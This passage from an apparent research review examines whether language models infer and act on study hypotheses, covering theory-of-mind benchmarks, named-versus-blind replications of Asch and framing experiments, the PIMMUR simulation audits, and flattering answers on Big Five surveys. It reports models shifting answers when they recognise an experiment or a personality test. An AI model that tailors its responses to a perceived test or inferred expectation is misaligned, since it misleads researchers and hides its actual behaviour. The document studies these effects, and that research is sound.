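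| Exaggerates stereotypes | Shows the predicted effect | Shows the intuitive effect instead |
| Varies too little | Shows small but significant differences in either direction | Shows small but significant differences in either direction |

The second column is the one that bears on the demand explanation. But a model that misreads the study's purpose would not show the predicted effect there, even if it tends to answer in line with the hypothesis it infers, so the researcher also needs the model's guess about the purpose.

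Cui and colleagues' null results are a step towards this test, but a null effect isn't necessarily a failed hypothesis, since researchers sometimes predict no difference or report comparisons they had no view about. The percentage that came out significant also doesn't show which direction those effects ran. If most of the false positives ran in the direction the original researchers had predicted, low variation alone would be a poor explanation.

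Hoq and Weninger compared models with people more closely. Their 522 participants rated how accurate news headlines were, and some saw a label giving an AI system's verdict, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". The three hypotheses were that political alignment would affect the ratings, that the labels would shift them, and that the shift would vary between headlines. All three held in people, so the study can't show whether a model that reproduced them was following the hypotheses or human behaviour.

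The labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, after adjusting for the other factors in the analysis. The figure was 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma 2 and 16.8% for Llama 3.2, a very small model with about 3 billion parameters. Low variation alone could explain Llama's figure only if the standard deviation of its ratings were about one-eighth of people's. A simpler possibility is that Llama copied the label. It was asked to rate a headline's accuracy, and in the treatment condition the prompt also contained a verdict on that accuracy, so Llama could produce a large effect without inferring what the study was testing.

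Vivalt's study comes closest for direct forecasts. Her main results pool hypotheses that succeeded with those that failed, but they give some reason to think that the models don't just repeat what researchers hope for. Mean published effects generally rose with the mean forecasts, and Astra's line of best fit had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal. Forecasts that took every hypothesis at face value would probably have been much further off. Her replication package includes the study plans, questions, published results and forecasts, so someone could mark which hypotheses failed and calculate w for each model. To learn how models behave as participants, they would also have to give the models the original materials.

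## Theory-of-mind tests and the reading of questions

Inferring a researcher's hypothesis, unlike forecasting a result, can require a model to recognise that the researcher believes something the model considers false. For example, a model that expects to ignore ten unanimous peers would have to recognise that the researcher expects it to conform.

Inferring the hypothesis behind a prompt is a theory-of-mind task because it requires working out what the researcher expects to happen and how they want participants to behave. If the study has a cover story, the model must also recognize that the researcher wants participants to believe something false about the study. Psychologists have tested children on false-belief problems since the 1980s, and researchers now give similar tests to language models. Recent models pass the classic versions. But even when they can correctly state what a person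 believes, they often fail to use that belief to predict what the person will do.

### The false-belief test

The best-known test is a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

Sally will look in the basket, because she doesn't know that Anne moved the marble. A child who answers "the box" has predicted Sally's behaviour from where the marble is instead of where Sally thinks it is. Children usually begin to answer correctly at about four. In a related test, a child finds pencils in a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and must then say what somebody who hasn't looked inside would expect to find.

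Harder versions of the test nest one belief inside another. If Sally secretly watches Anne move the marble from the basket to the box, Sally will look in the box, but Anne will expect her to look in the basket. A model needs similar reasoning to see through a cover story, since it must work out what the researcher wants it to believe.

Psychologists have proposed two conditions for a valid theory-of-mind test, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) adopts both. The test must require the person to separate someone else's mental state from their own, and no simpler process should be able to produce the right answer. Sally's story is more likely to meet the second condition for a four-year-old than for a language model, whose training text probably contains the story and its answer many times.

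### The early dispute

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave false-belief tests to a version of GPT-3.5. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it got 93% right, about the level of a nine-year-old. The survey also reports that GPT-4, a stronger model, performed only at the level of a six- or seven-year-old under stricter controls. The easier tests probably overstated the models' ability.

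In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman responded to the optimistic claims by changing the tests in ways that seem trivial to people. A GPT-3 model that passed the original tests failed the altered versions. One such change would be to make Anne's box out of glass. Sally would see the marble as soon as she came back, so a model that still answered "the basket" would be following the familiar story without considering what Sally can see. According to de Haan and colleagues, Ullman concluded that the model didn't really understand the principle behind the tests.

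Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with adults in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. One of their tests uses stories in which people are sarcastic, speak in metaphors or tell white lies. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 did about as well as the adults on this test. The stories vary more than the Sally-Anne story, so a model can't pass by remembering a single plot. However, psychologists had used this kind of test for decades before GPT-4, so its training text may have included examples.

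The survey also describes an objection by Riemer and colleagues, who distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict behaviour from stated beliefs, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a partner. They found that a model could do well on literal tests without adapting to a partner. A participant that acts on a researcher's expectation needs something like the functional kind, because it has to change its own response.

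### What newer models get right and wrong

Newer models do better on altered stories. Many are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. De Haan and colleagues gave some of these models the established tests and new stories based on Ullman's principles, because his originals may be in the models' training data. Reasoning models were consistently more robust to the alterations. The researchers think these models find the right answer more reliably but haven't gained a fundamentally new form of theory of mind.

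GPT-5 was nearly perfect on a false-belief test reported in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The test measures the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know where an object is overestimate the chance that an uninformed person will look there. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container where the character believed the object to be and 0% to its true location. GPT-4o was erratic, assigning the correct container only 43% when the story didn't reveal where the object had gone and about 77% when it did.

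Stories with several nested beliefs are still difficult for language models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on stories with up to four levels of nested belief. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% and GPT-4o 61%, but in three of five comparisons within a model family, the reasoning model did worse than its non-reasoning counterpart. Giving o3 more reasoning effort lowered its score from 84% to 69%.

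Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning harms performance on complex theory-of-mind tasks, but some of the errors they recorded for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 may have been unfinished answers. They report limiting each response to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). English text averages about four characters per token, so the limit would cut a response off at roughly 8,000 characters. DeepSeek-R1's errors peaked at 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

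Models also perform poorly when beliefs change over time. On DynToM, a set of questions about people's mental states across a series of connected scenes, they scored 44.7% below people on average, according to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026). They did worst when they had to reason about how a mental state had shifted. This could matter in studies with many rounds, where a model taking part may need to revise its view of the study's purpose.

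### Knowing what someone believes and using it

A model can know what somebody believes and still ignore it when predicting what they will do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. Each story comes with three questions:

- **Mental state.** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
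- **Behaviour.** Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
- **Judgement.** Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "see" and "notice", so a model has to infer from everyday knowledge that Mary can't see into the can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three human annotators considered valid.

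They tested 21 models, including GPT-5 in a later revision. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of them. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
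| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

A score far below 50% means that a model keeps making the same mistake. GPT-4o called the character's behaviour unreasonable in about 85% of the stories, as if Mary knew about the mould. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control. When told to think step by step, it reasoned about the danger of the snake but never considered that the neighbour couldn't see it.

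Gu and colleagues asked human participants the questions for 50 of the stories. The participants' accuracy fell far less than the models' between the mental-state question and the other two.

The near-perfect scores on the mental-state question do not by themselves show that models infer beliefs. Every main character in SimpleToM is unaware of the important fact, so a model that always answered "no" would also score 100%. Gu and colleagues chose such stories because a model could predict the behaviour of a character who knows the truth from the facts alone, without considering her beliefs. Adding some characters who do know the truth would show how much of the score comes from inference, and the gap between stating a character's belief and using it to predict her behaviour might turn out smaller.

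### What closes the gap

Gu and colleagues reminded models of their own answers to the mental-state question before asking about behaviour or judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. GPT-4o's rose from 50% to 83% on behaviour and from 15% to 42% on judgement. A general instruction to think step by step helped less, and left all three models tested below 40% on judgement. An instruction to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of raised those judgement scores to between 78% and 87%. The models could evidently use the character's beliefs, but often did so only when the prompt drew attention to them.

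In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three fairly small models to find out whether models lack the ability to apply beliefs or have it but fail to use it. Llama-3.1-8B recognised 99.4% of the mental states in SimpleToM but predicted only 28.9% of the behaviours. A reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2%, which suggests that it has the ability but fails to use it. Worked examples raised the behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%, so they didn't teach the model to apply beliefs in general.

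The size of the gap also depends on the test. On OpenToM, another set of stories, the three models were at most 8.5 percentage points better at identifying characters' attitudes than at reasoning from beliefs. On DynToM, one of the three models did better on the applied questions. These comparisons are less exact than SimpleToM's because the two kinds of question aren't in matched pairs on these tests.

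Mentioning the right question in a prompt can improve a model's predictions. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan et al., 2026) studied Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options instead of writing text. Jev predicted behaviour correctly in 65% of 200 SimpleToM stories. Its accuracy rose to 80.5% when the prompt included the question about the character's awareness without an answer, and to 88.5% when it also included Jev's own answer. With the opposite answer, accuracy was still 75.5%. But across the 400 stories in the full experiment, three of four similar models did worse with the added question, so the effect isn't general.

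Newer models haven't clearly closed the gap between questions about mental states and other questions. Chung and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-Luna on 891 SimpleToM questions, and it answered 49.7% correctly. If a third of those questions were about mental states and Luna got nearly all of them right, it got only about a quarter of the others right. Luna ran at low reasoning effort, and more might have helped. None of these studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026.

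Comparisons between the teams' results need caution. The same version of GPT-3.5 averaged 24% on SimpleToM in Gu and colleagues' tests and 55% on the questions Chung and colleagues used. Differences in the prompts or in the choice of stories may explain the gap, but it is still a reason to doubt small differences between models.

### Stating a study's aim and acting on it

SimpleToM suggests that a model might correctly state a study's aim and still not act on it. The PIMMUR auditors' recognition question resembles the question about Mary's awareness because each requires the model to describe a mental state. A model could answer "conformity" to the recognition question, yet choose an option without considering the researcher's aim when given only the ten-peers prompt.

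The reminders also suggest that asking a model for the study's purpose before giving it the task in the same conversation may change how it responds to the task. The model could be affected similarly if it mentions the purpose spontaneously in its chain of thought.

SimpleToM, though, asks models to predict or judge somebody else's behaviour, whereas a participant that acts on a hypothesis changes its own behaviour. *BASIS* (2026) comes closer by giving models interactive tasks that depend on another person's beliefs. Models generally did better at these tasks when they explicitly used the mental states they had inferred, so they had an obvious reason to use them. A study participant may have no such reason to help the researcher.

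### Working out what a questioner meant

Someone who hears a "why" question usually has to infer which alternative the questioner has in mind. When the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he famously replied, "because that's where the money is". He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all.

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people and language models infer the unstated alternative behind a "why" question. They wrote five scenarios with three versions of each, making 15 contexts. In one, a room is hot, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Sally opens the window, and somebody asks why. The questioner might want to know why Sally did it instead of Frank, or why she opened the window instead of turning on the air conditioning.

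Two hundred people took part, in four groups of about 50. One group chose which of three alternatives the questioner had in mind. The other groups never saw the why-question and each made a different judgement:

- **Prior expectation.** What could happen next? (They answered before learning what Sally did.)
- **Closeness.** Which alternative is most similar to what happened?
- **Hindsight expectation.** What could have happened instead?

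Hindsight expectation best predicted which alternative people attributed to the questioner. It accounted for 67% of the variation in their choices, compared with 37% for closeness and 33% for prior expectation. People seem to consider what would surprise a questioner who knows the outcome. In the example, learning that Sally acted makes it more natural to wonder why she chose the window.

Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same four tasks to four models, 50 times for each context. They compared each model's choices with its own judgements of hindsight expectation and counted how often its most frequent choice matched people's.

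| Respondents | Variation explained by hindsight expectation | Agreement with people's most common choice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 37% | 10 of 15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31% | 12 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 6 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 5 of 15 |

Random guessing would match people's choice in about 5 of 15 contexts. The two larger models did better than that, and their hindsight judgements were the best predictor of their choices, as in people. The two small models did little or no better than chance. Closeness had no clear positive effect on any model's choices, although it did predict people's. With only 15 contexts, we can't conclude much from the difference between GPT-5.2 and Llama.

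Besch and Gerstenberg also compared the full spread of answers using cross-entropy, where lower is better. The four models scored from 1.65 to 2.63, all worse than the 1.10 that random guessing would have scored. But cross-entropy heavily penalises a model that always gives the same answer. If 70% of people choose one alternative and a model chooses it 50 times out of 50, the model scores about 1.4, which is worse than random guessing even though the model agrees with most people. The count of matching choices is therefore a better guide to whether a model understands the question as people do.

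The researchers conclude that models struggle to infer the implicit meaning of why-questions. That conclusion is fair for the small models but somewhat harsh on the larger ones, which had to answer with a single letter and couldn't reason first. The scoring also has no independent right answer because the questioners are fictional. A model that disagrees with people has departed from the usual interpretation without necessarily misreading anyone's mind.

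This is the closest controlled test of how well models infer a questioner's purpose. It resembles hypothesis inference in an important way, because a study prompt rarely includes the condition the researcher is comparing it with. The control for the ten-peers prompt might mention no peers, in which case the study tests whether other people's choices matter at all, or it might have five peers choose each option, in which case the study tests whether unanimity matters. A model that names "conformity" may still fail to identify which contrast the researcher has in mind.

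### How far the tests transfer

False-belief stories give a reader far more help than study prompts do. The story names Sally and describes everything she saw, and the question is about her. The why-question study also supplies the questioner and three possible interpretations. A study prompt usually doesn't mention a researcher, so a model must consider the author's beliefs without being told to. SimpleToM suggests that models are weakest at this, since they did much better when the prompt specified whose awareness to consider.

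Most of these tests also require the model to predict behaviour from beliefs. Hypothesis inference requires the reverse, because the researcher has already acted by writing the prompt and the model must work out why. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) describes tests of this backward inference in two invented settings. GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs in one setting predicted those in the other (correlation 0.78), but its inferences about desires did not do so reliably. If newer models have the same weakness, they may infer the outcome a researcher expects more consistently than the conduct the researcher would approve of.

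Familiar templates probably inflate some scores. GPT-5 was nearly perfect at predicting where a character would look for a moved object, yet it predicted behaviour correctly in only 64% of SimpleToM's everyday stories. Both tasks require it to use a false belief, but only the moved-object task follows a famous plot. Gu and colleagues noticed a similar pattern within SimpleToM, where three models judged behaviour somewhat better in stories about misleading containers, which resemble the Smarties test.

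High scores on classic tests don't show that a model could infer the purpose of an unfamiliar study. The scores matter less for famous experiments, whose purpose a model can recall. But multiple-choice tests may understate how well a model would answer an open question about a study's purpose. Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models did much better on questions about nested beliefs when given no answer options, apparently because the models had been picking the most likely option instead of working the answer out.

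A more direct test could adapt Sally's story. Researchers would show a model the same study prompt with one of two notes about the prompt's author. One note would say the author has long argued that language models give in to peer pressure, and the other would say the author has long argued that they resist it. The researchers would ask what result the author expects and, in a fresh conversation, what result the model itself predicts. If the model can separate the author's beliefs from its own, its answer to the first question should change with the note, but its own prediction should stay the same. A harder version would leave out the notes and convey the author's view only through the wording of the prompt.

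## Experiments that hide or reveal a study's purpose

To test whether knowing a study's purpose affects a model's answers, researchers need to change what the model knows and see whether its answers change, which recognition tests don't do. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) made such a change by naming Asch's experiment in the prompt. One model went from never following a wrong majority to following it in 83% of trials, while the name had no effect on two others. Experiments that hide the purpose are harder to interpret because the rewritten prompts usually also hide information that the task depends on. The best test would randomly tell models either a hypothesis or its reverse, but nobody appears to have published one with models as the participants.

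### What an ideal experiment would vary

Suppose a model names conformity as the subject of the ten-peers prompt and, in a fresh conversation, picks Option A. It may have picked A because it recognised the study, or for some unrelated reason. Comparing models that do and don't recognise the study can't show which explanation is right, because the two groups probably differ in many other ways.

An ideal experiment would keep the task the same and vary only what the model knows about the hypothesis. Researchers could add one of three sentences to the ten-peers prompt at random. One would tell the model that the researchers expect it to follow its peers, another that they expect it to resist, and the third would be an irrelevant remark of the same length. Each sentence would also appear in a control prompt where five peers chose each option. The effect of the stated expectation is then:

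D = (A with unanimous peers − A with divided peers, told "follow") − (A with unanimous peers − A with divided peers, told "resist")

Here A is the percentage of runs in which the model picks Option A. If unanimous peers raise A by 50 percentage points when the model reads "follow" and by 20 points when it reads "resist", D is 30 points. The reversed hypothesis is useful because a model that would conform anyway has little room to conform more.

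The added sentence should only state an expectation, as in de Quidt and colleagues' weak pushes. Even then, a large D would only show that the model acts on a hypothesis stated in the prompt. To test whether it acts on a hypothesis it has inferred, researchers also have to hide the purpose, which is hard to do without changing the task.

### Naming the experiment in the prompt

Bose's benchmark runs classic psychology experiments on models in two versions. In the named version, the model is told which experiment it is taking part in, such as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. The blind version presents the same task as routine. Each task also has a textbook form and a form with invented content, which the model is less likely to have seen in training.

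In the Asch task, five scripted participants give the same wrong answer before the model responds. Bose ran it on gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to run, and on two Llama models. Only gpt-oss-120B took part in the other experiments, which include three well-known effects:

- **Framing.** People choose a safe option more often when a problem describes gains than when it describes the equivalent losses.
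- **Anchoring.** An arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it.
- **Sunk cost.** People persist with a failing project because they have already spent money on it.

The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B. An anchoring score of 0 means the number had no effect on the model's answer, and 1 means the model repeated the number.

| Effect | Content | Blind | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (wrong answers that follow the group) | Textbook | 0% | 83.3% |
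| | Invented | 0% | 39.2% |
| Framing (difference in safe choices) | Textbook | 2 points | 62 points |
| | Invented | 2 points | 79 points |
| Anchoring (score) | Textbook | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Invented | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost (difference in continuing) | Textbook | 0 points | 0 points |
| | Invented | 0 points | 0 points |

When gpt-oss-120B followed the group, it stated the correct length of the line and then gave the group's answer anyway, so it hadn't misread the task. It conformed 83% of the time, more than twice the human rate of about 37%, so it evidently wasn't reproducing the published percentage. It gave the response the experiment is famous for in most runs, as one would expect if each run started from the same knowledge of the experiment. The two Llama models conformed in less than 1% of trials, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

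The framing result suggests that the model knew the design as well as the topic. It saw only the gains or only the losses. Without the name, it almost always chose the safe option in either version. With the name, it still chose the safe option 99% of the time for gains but only 38% of the time for losses, so it changed its answer only in the condition where the effect requires a change. A survey respondent who knows the hypothesis but sees one condition would often not know whether to change their answer. Remembering the textbook answer can't fully explain the result, because the effect was larger with invented content. However, Bose used only one scenario of each kind.

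Naming the experiment didn't always produce the expected result. It made no difference in the sunk-cost task, which stated that continuing had poor prospects. It also made no difference in the anchoring task, where gpt-oss-120B ignored the anchor when it could recall the answer and repeated it when the quantity was invented. Bose points out that repeating the anchor may be reasonable, since the model had no other information about the quantity. If the model supplied the expected outcome whenever it recognized the experiment, it should have shown a sunk-cost effect and anchored on the textbook questions too.

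The name could also affect the model's behaviour without the model inferring what the researcher expects. "Conformity" describes the behaviour, so the model may read it as an instruction. Telling a model that it is a participant in a famous experiment may also lead it to play that role. Bose proposes using wrong labels, such as calling the conformity task an anchoring study, but hasn't yet tried this. A model that only follows labels should then stop conforming, while one that has identified the experiment for itself might continue.

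Bose didn't ask whether the models recognised the blind version. If gpt-oss-120B did recognise it without the label, that would be a clear case of recognition without a demand effect, because the model answered correctly every time.

One-sentence personas changed the results considerably. A persona that was "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others" eliminated conformity in all three models, which is unsurprising because the description is nearly an instruction not to conform. But the same persona reversed the framing effect when the prompt named the experiment, to −32 points with textbook content and −46 with invented content. The persona's description doesn't mention gains or losses, so the model seems to have expressed the persona's independence by answering against the effect it associated with the named experiment. Corneille and Lush would call a person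 who did this reactant.

A warm, cooperative persona raised conformity instead. In the named version, Llama 3.3 70B's conformity rate rose from 0.4% to 46% on the textbook lines but reached only 4% when the task used invented symbols, so its conformity apparently depended on familiar material. With the same persona, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 97% of textbook trials and 86% of those with invented symbols.

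### The PIMMUR reproductions

*The PIMMUR Principles* instead tried to remove cues. After finding that current models identified a simulation's purpose in 65.2% of cases, it re-ran five published simulations in their original and redesigned forms.

| Simulation | Main change in the redesign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Friendships among three agents | Agents infer relationships from conversation | Balanced outcomes fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
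| Herd behaviour | Agents talk to peers instead of reading a count of their answers | Agents switched answers less often |
| Growth of a social network | Agents no longer see how many friends others have | No significant change |
| Spread of fake news | No order to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Telephone game | No order to be accurate | Messages drifted from the original faster |

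#### Social balance

In the friendship simulation, each of three agents likes or dislikes each of the other two. In the auditors' version of balance theory, the group is balanced if all three are friends, if two friends share an enemy, or if all three are enemies. The auditors ran the simulation with Llama-3-70B ten times from each of the 64 possible patterns of likes and dislikes, and checked for balance after ten rounds.

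The redesign gave the agents names and personalities, let them describe their feelings in their own words, and made them learn about the others' relationship from group conversation instead of from the prompt. The proportion of balanced outcomes fell by 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 21 to 32.

The auditors introduced the changes in steps (an ablation) to find out which ones mattered. Changing how the agents interacted had a negligible effect by itself. The drop was 14 points with diverse profiles and 26 points with the changes meant to keep agents unaware. The 26-point drop probably reflects all the changes together, because the auditors describe the variants as incremental and the complete redesign produced the same drop. If so, the unawareness step accounts for only about 12 points, but the auditors attribute the whole difference to the agents' knowledge of the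 theory.

Even the 12 points may not come from hiding the hypothesis. The unawareness step hides the relationship between the other two agents, which an agent needs to know to side with a friend against an enemy. If it misreads the conversation, it can't reliably produce a balanced group even when trying to. People who had never heard of balance theory would probably also produce fewer balanced groups under these conditions.

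The agents' reasoning gives the auditors some support. In the redesigned version, an agent that liked two mutual enemies typically noted the imbalance but stayed friends with both, so it had the relevant information and still didn't act as the theory predicts. However, the auditors don't report how many agents understood the relationships correctly.

They also overstate the result in writing that balance "vanishes". If a balanced pattern requires both members of each pair to feel the same way, only 5 of the 64 starting patterns (8%) are balanced. By the end, 34% of the redesigned groups were balanced. The agents had become friendlier, which could explain much of the remaining balance, because three mutual friends form a balanced group.

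Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling half the groups in the redesigned simulation that it tests balance theory and changing nothing else. If the agents' knowledge of the theory produced the original result, balance should rise in those groups even though the relationships remain hidden.

#### Herd behaviour

The herd experiment has the same problem. GPT-4o-mini answered 2,152 questions, most about everyday social situations and some about difficult science. In the original version, the prompt then stated how many other agents had chosen each answer. In the redesign, the model discussed the question with peers who favoured a particular answer, and had to work out what the group thought.

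The auditors report an odds ratio of 1.54, which apparently means the odds of switching were about 1.5 times as high in the original version as in the redesigned one. For example, if 40% of agents switched in the redesigned version, about 51% would switch in the original. But the regression formula in their methods doesn't include the version of the experiment, so it isn't clear how they calculated the ratio.

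A stated count makes the study's purpose more obvious, but it is also clearer evidence of what the peers think. A conversation makes the majority view less clear and may include weak arguments for the wrong answer. Either difference could reduce switching even in a model that had not inferred the study's purpose.

#### Network growth

In the network simulation, agents join one at a time and choose up to three friends. The researchers wanted to know whether popular agents would attract more friends, leaving a few agents with very many connections. The original prompt showed each newcomer how many friends everyone had, which strongly hinted at the hypothesis. The redesign hid these numbers and had newcomers chat with every existing member before choosing.

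The pattern hardly changed. To describe it, the auditors fitted a power law, in which the share of agents with k friends is proportional to:

k^(−α)

A larger α means that very popular agents are rarer. The value of α was 1.90 in the original version and 2.13 in the redesign, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the displayed numbers had produced the pattern by revealing what the researchers expected, hiding those numbers should have weakened the pattern.

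The comparison isn't very precise, though. With α at 1.90, having ten times as many friends is about 80 times rarer, and with α at 2.13 it is about 135 times rarer. The confidence interval for the difference in α runs from −0.37 to 0.84, and a difference of 0.84 would raise the 80 to about 550. The auditors ran five networks of 300 agents for each version because the conversations made larger networks expensive. The two versions might also produce similar networks for different reasons, such as popularity in one and friendly personalities in the other.

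#### Fake news and the telephone game

The auditors ran the fake-news simulation with 30 GPT-3.5 Turbo agents over 20 rounds, using six false stories. Removing the instruction to show confirmation bias lowered the proportion of agents who believed the story at the end by 23 percentage points. When the auditors reworded the prompts, the difference was still 16 points.

The prompt told these agents how to behave, so they didn't have to infer anything about the study. They repeated the instruction verbatim in their reasoning before endorsing the story. Without the instruction, they often mentioned the need for independent verification. The drop therefore shows that explicit instructions can produce a result that researchers mistake for spontaneous behaviour, but it doesn't test whether models act on hypotheses they have guessed.

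The same is true of the telephone game, in which 15 agents pass a message along a chain. The agents were originally instructed to be as accurate as possible. When the auditors removed this instruction, the messages lost their meaning faster, and the loss wasn't significantly different from that in chains whose agents were told to be inaccurate.

### Flattering answers to personality questions

In an early experiment, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) varied how obvious a personality test was while keeping the questions the same. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, they had models rate each item of a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits from 1 to 5. Each conversation contained between one and 20 items, and seeing more items together made it much easier for the models to tell that they were taking a personality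 test.

GPT-4's answers became more flattering as the number of items increased. The last column shows each change divided by the standard deviation of people's scores.

| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty items at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
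| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 standard deviations for GPT-4 and 0.98 for Llama 3. Salecha and colleagues found the same tendency in every model they tested, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and PaLM 2. Paraphrasing the items or changing their order made little difference.

A model that agrees more when it sees many statements could produce part of this pattern. To check, the researchers reversed the items by adding negations, so that agreeing would lower the trait score. GPT-4's average change fell to 0.54 standard deviations but didn't disappear, so agreement alone can't account for the result.

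When given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised that they came from a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Models that recognised the survey more often also tended to change their answers more. These models were also generally more capable, so recognition may not have caused the larger change.

Showing more items also changes the task, because the model can try to make its answers consistent with one another. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, found that this kind of change can affect a model's choices even when it gives no obvious hint of a hypothesis. They asked models to make 25 budget decisions, either one after another or all in a single prompt, and scored how well the choices fitted a consistent set of preferences, on a scale where 1 is perfect.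 In decisions about risk, the single prompt lowered the score from 0.953 to 0.841 for a small Llama model and from 0.980 to 0.739 for a small Qwen model. It made almost no difference to GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

This only partly explains what Salecha and colleagues found. Grouping the budget decisions mainly affected small models and made their choices less coherent, whereas grouping the personality items affected larger models more and shifted their answers in a flattering direction.

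Salecha and colleagues found better evidence by telling GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey. Its answers became more flattering even when it saw only one item, by about as much as when it saw five items without being told. The item was the same, so the added statement must have caused the change.

That statement disclosed the kind of test but no hypothesis. Personality questionnaires don't usually come with a predicted score, and flattering answers are closer to what people approve of than to what a researcher expects to find. Part of the change may also have a simpler explanation. GPT-4's averages for single items were all fairly close to 3, the middle of the scale. An isolated question about its personality may have led it to answer neutrally, while the mention of a survey may have led it to describe a particular person. That wouldn't explain why the person it described was agreeable.

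### What a blinded model assumes

Blinding is standard in human research, but it can create a problem when a language model simulates the participant. Gui and Toubia (2025) show in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that changing one detail in a prompt also changes how the model fills in details the prompt leaves out.

They asked GPT-4o-mini to play a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the normal price. Before studying purchases, they had the model fill in missing facts about the situation. When the product cost more, the model gave a higher figure for what the customer had paid last time. It also assumed that the product would take longer to expire and that a competing product cost more. In a real experiment, raising the price on the label would change none of these.

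The model's purchases were also implausible. Among about 1,000 people who answered similar questions, demand fell as the price rose. The model's simulated demand rose and then fell, even after Gui and Toubia excluded the unusual case of a free product.

Two formulas show how this can happen. Let u stand for the unstated facts, such as the type of shop. In a proper experiment, the price p doesn't affect them:

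P(buy) = Σ P(buy | p, u) × P(u)

A model that infers the situation from the price instead calculates something like:

P(buy) = Σ P(buy | p, u) × P(u | p)

Suppose that half of all shops are expensive and half are cheap. At $5, a customer buys the product 80% of the time in an expensive shop and 40% of the time in a cheap one. At $8, the figures are 60% and 10%. If the researcher sets the price at random, purchases fall from 60% to 35% as the price rises. But suppose the model infers that a shop charging $5 is 90% likely to be cheap and one charging $8 is 90% likely to be expensive. Purchases then rise from 44% to 55%, even though the model buys less at the higher price in either kind of shop.

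Randomising the prices doesn't prevent this, because a model constructs the customer and the shop after reading the price. Human customers and their shops exist before a researcher assigns a price, so random assignment makes the groups similar on average.

A blinded model can therefore respond to a treatment in misleading ways without guessing what the study is about. The ten-peers prompt may cause this too, because a model could assume that the ten people had good reasons for choosing A and pick it as the better option.

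Adding detail to the prompt helps only up to a point. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing product in a simulation about Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coke only if it cost no more than the competitor, whereas real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. In another test, the researchers gradually increased the number of facts about each customer from 14 to 30. The model's errors shrank at first and then grew, possibly because it gave too much weight to facts that people would ignore.

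#### Disclosing the design

Gui and Toubia argue that the blinded prompt is ambiguous. "The product is priced at $8" could mean that a researcher set the price or that the customer happened to find it at that price. The two readings call for different answers, so no model can give one answer that is correct for both.

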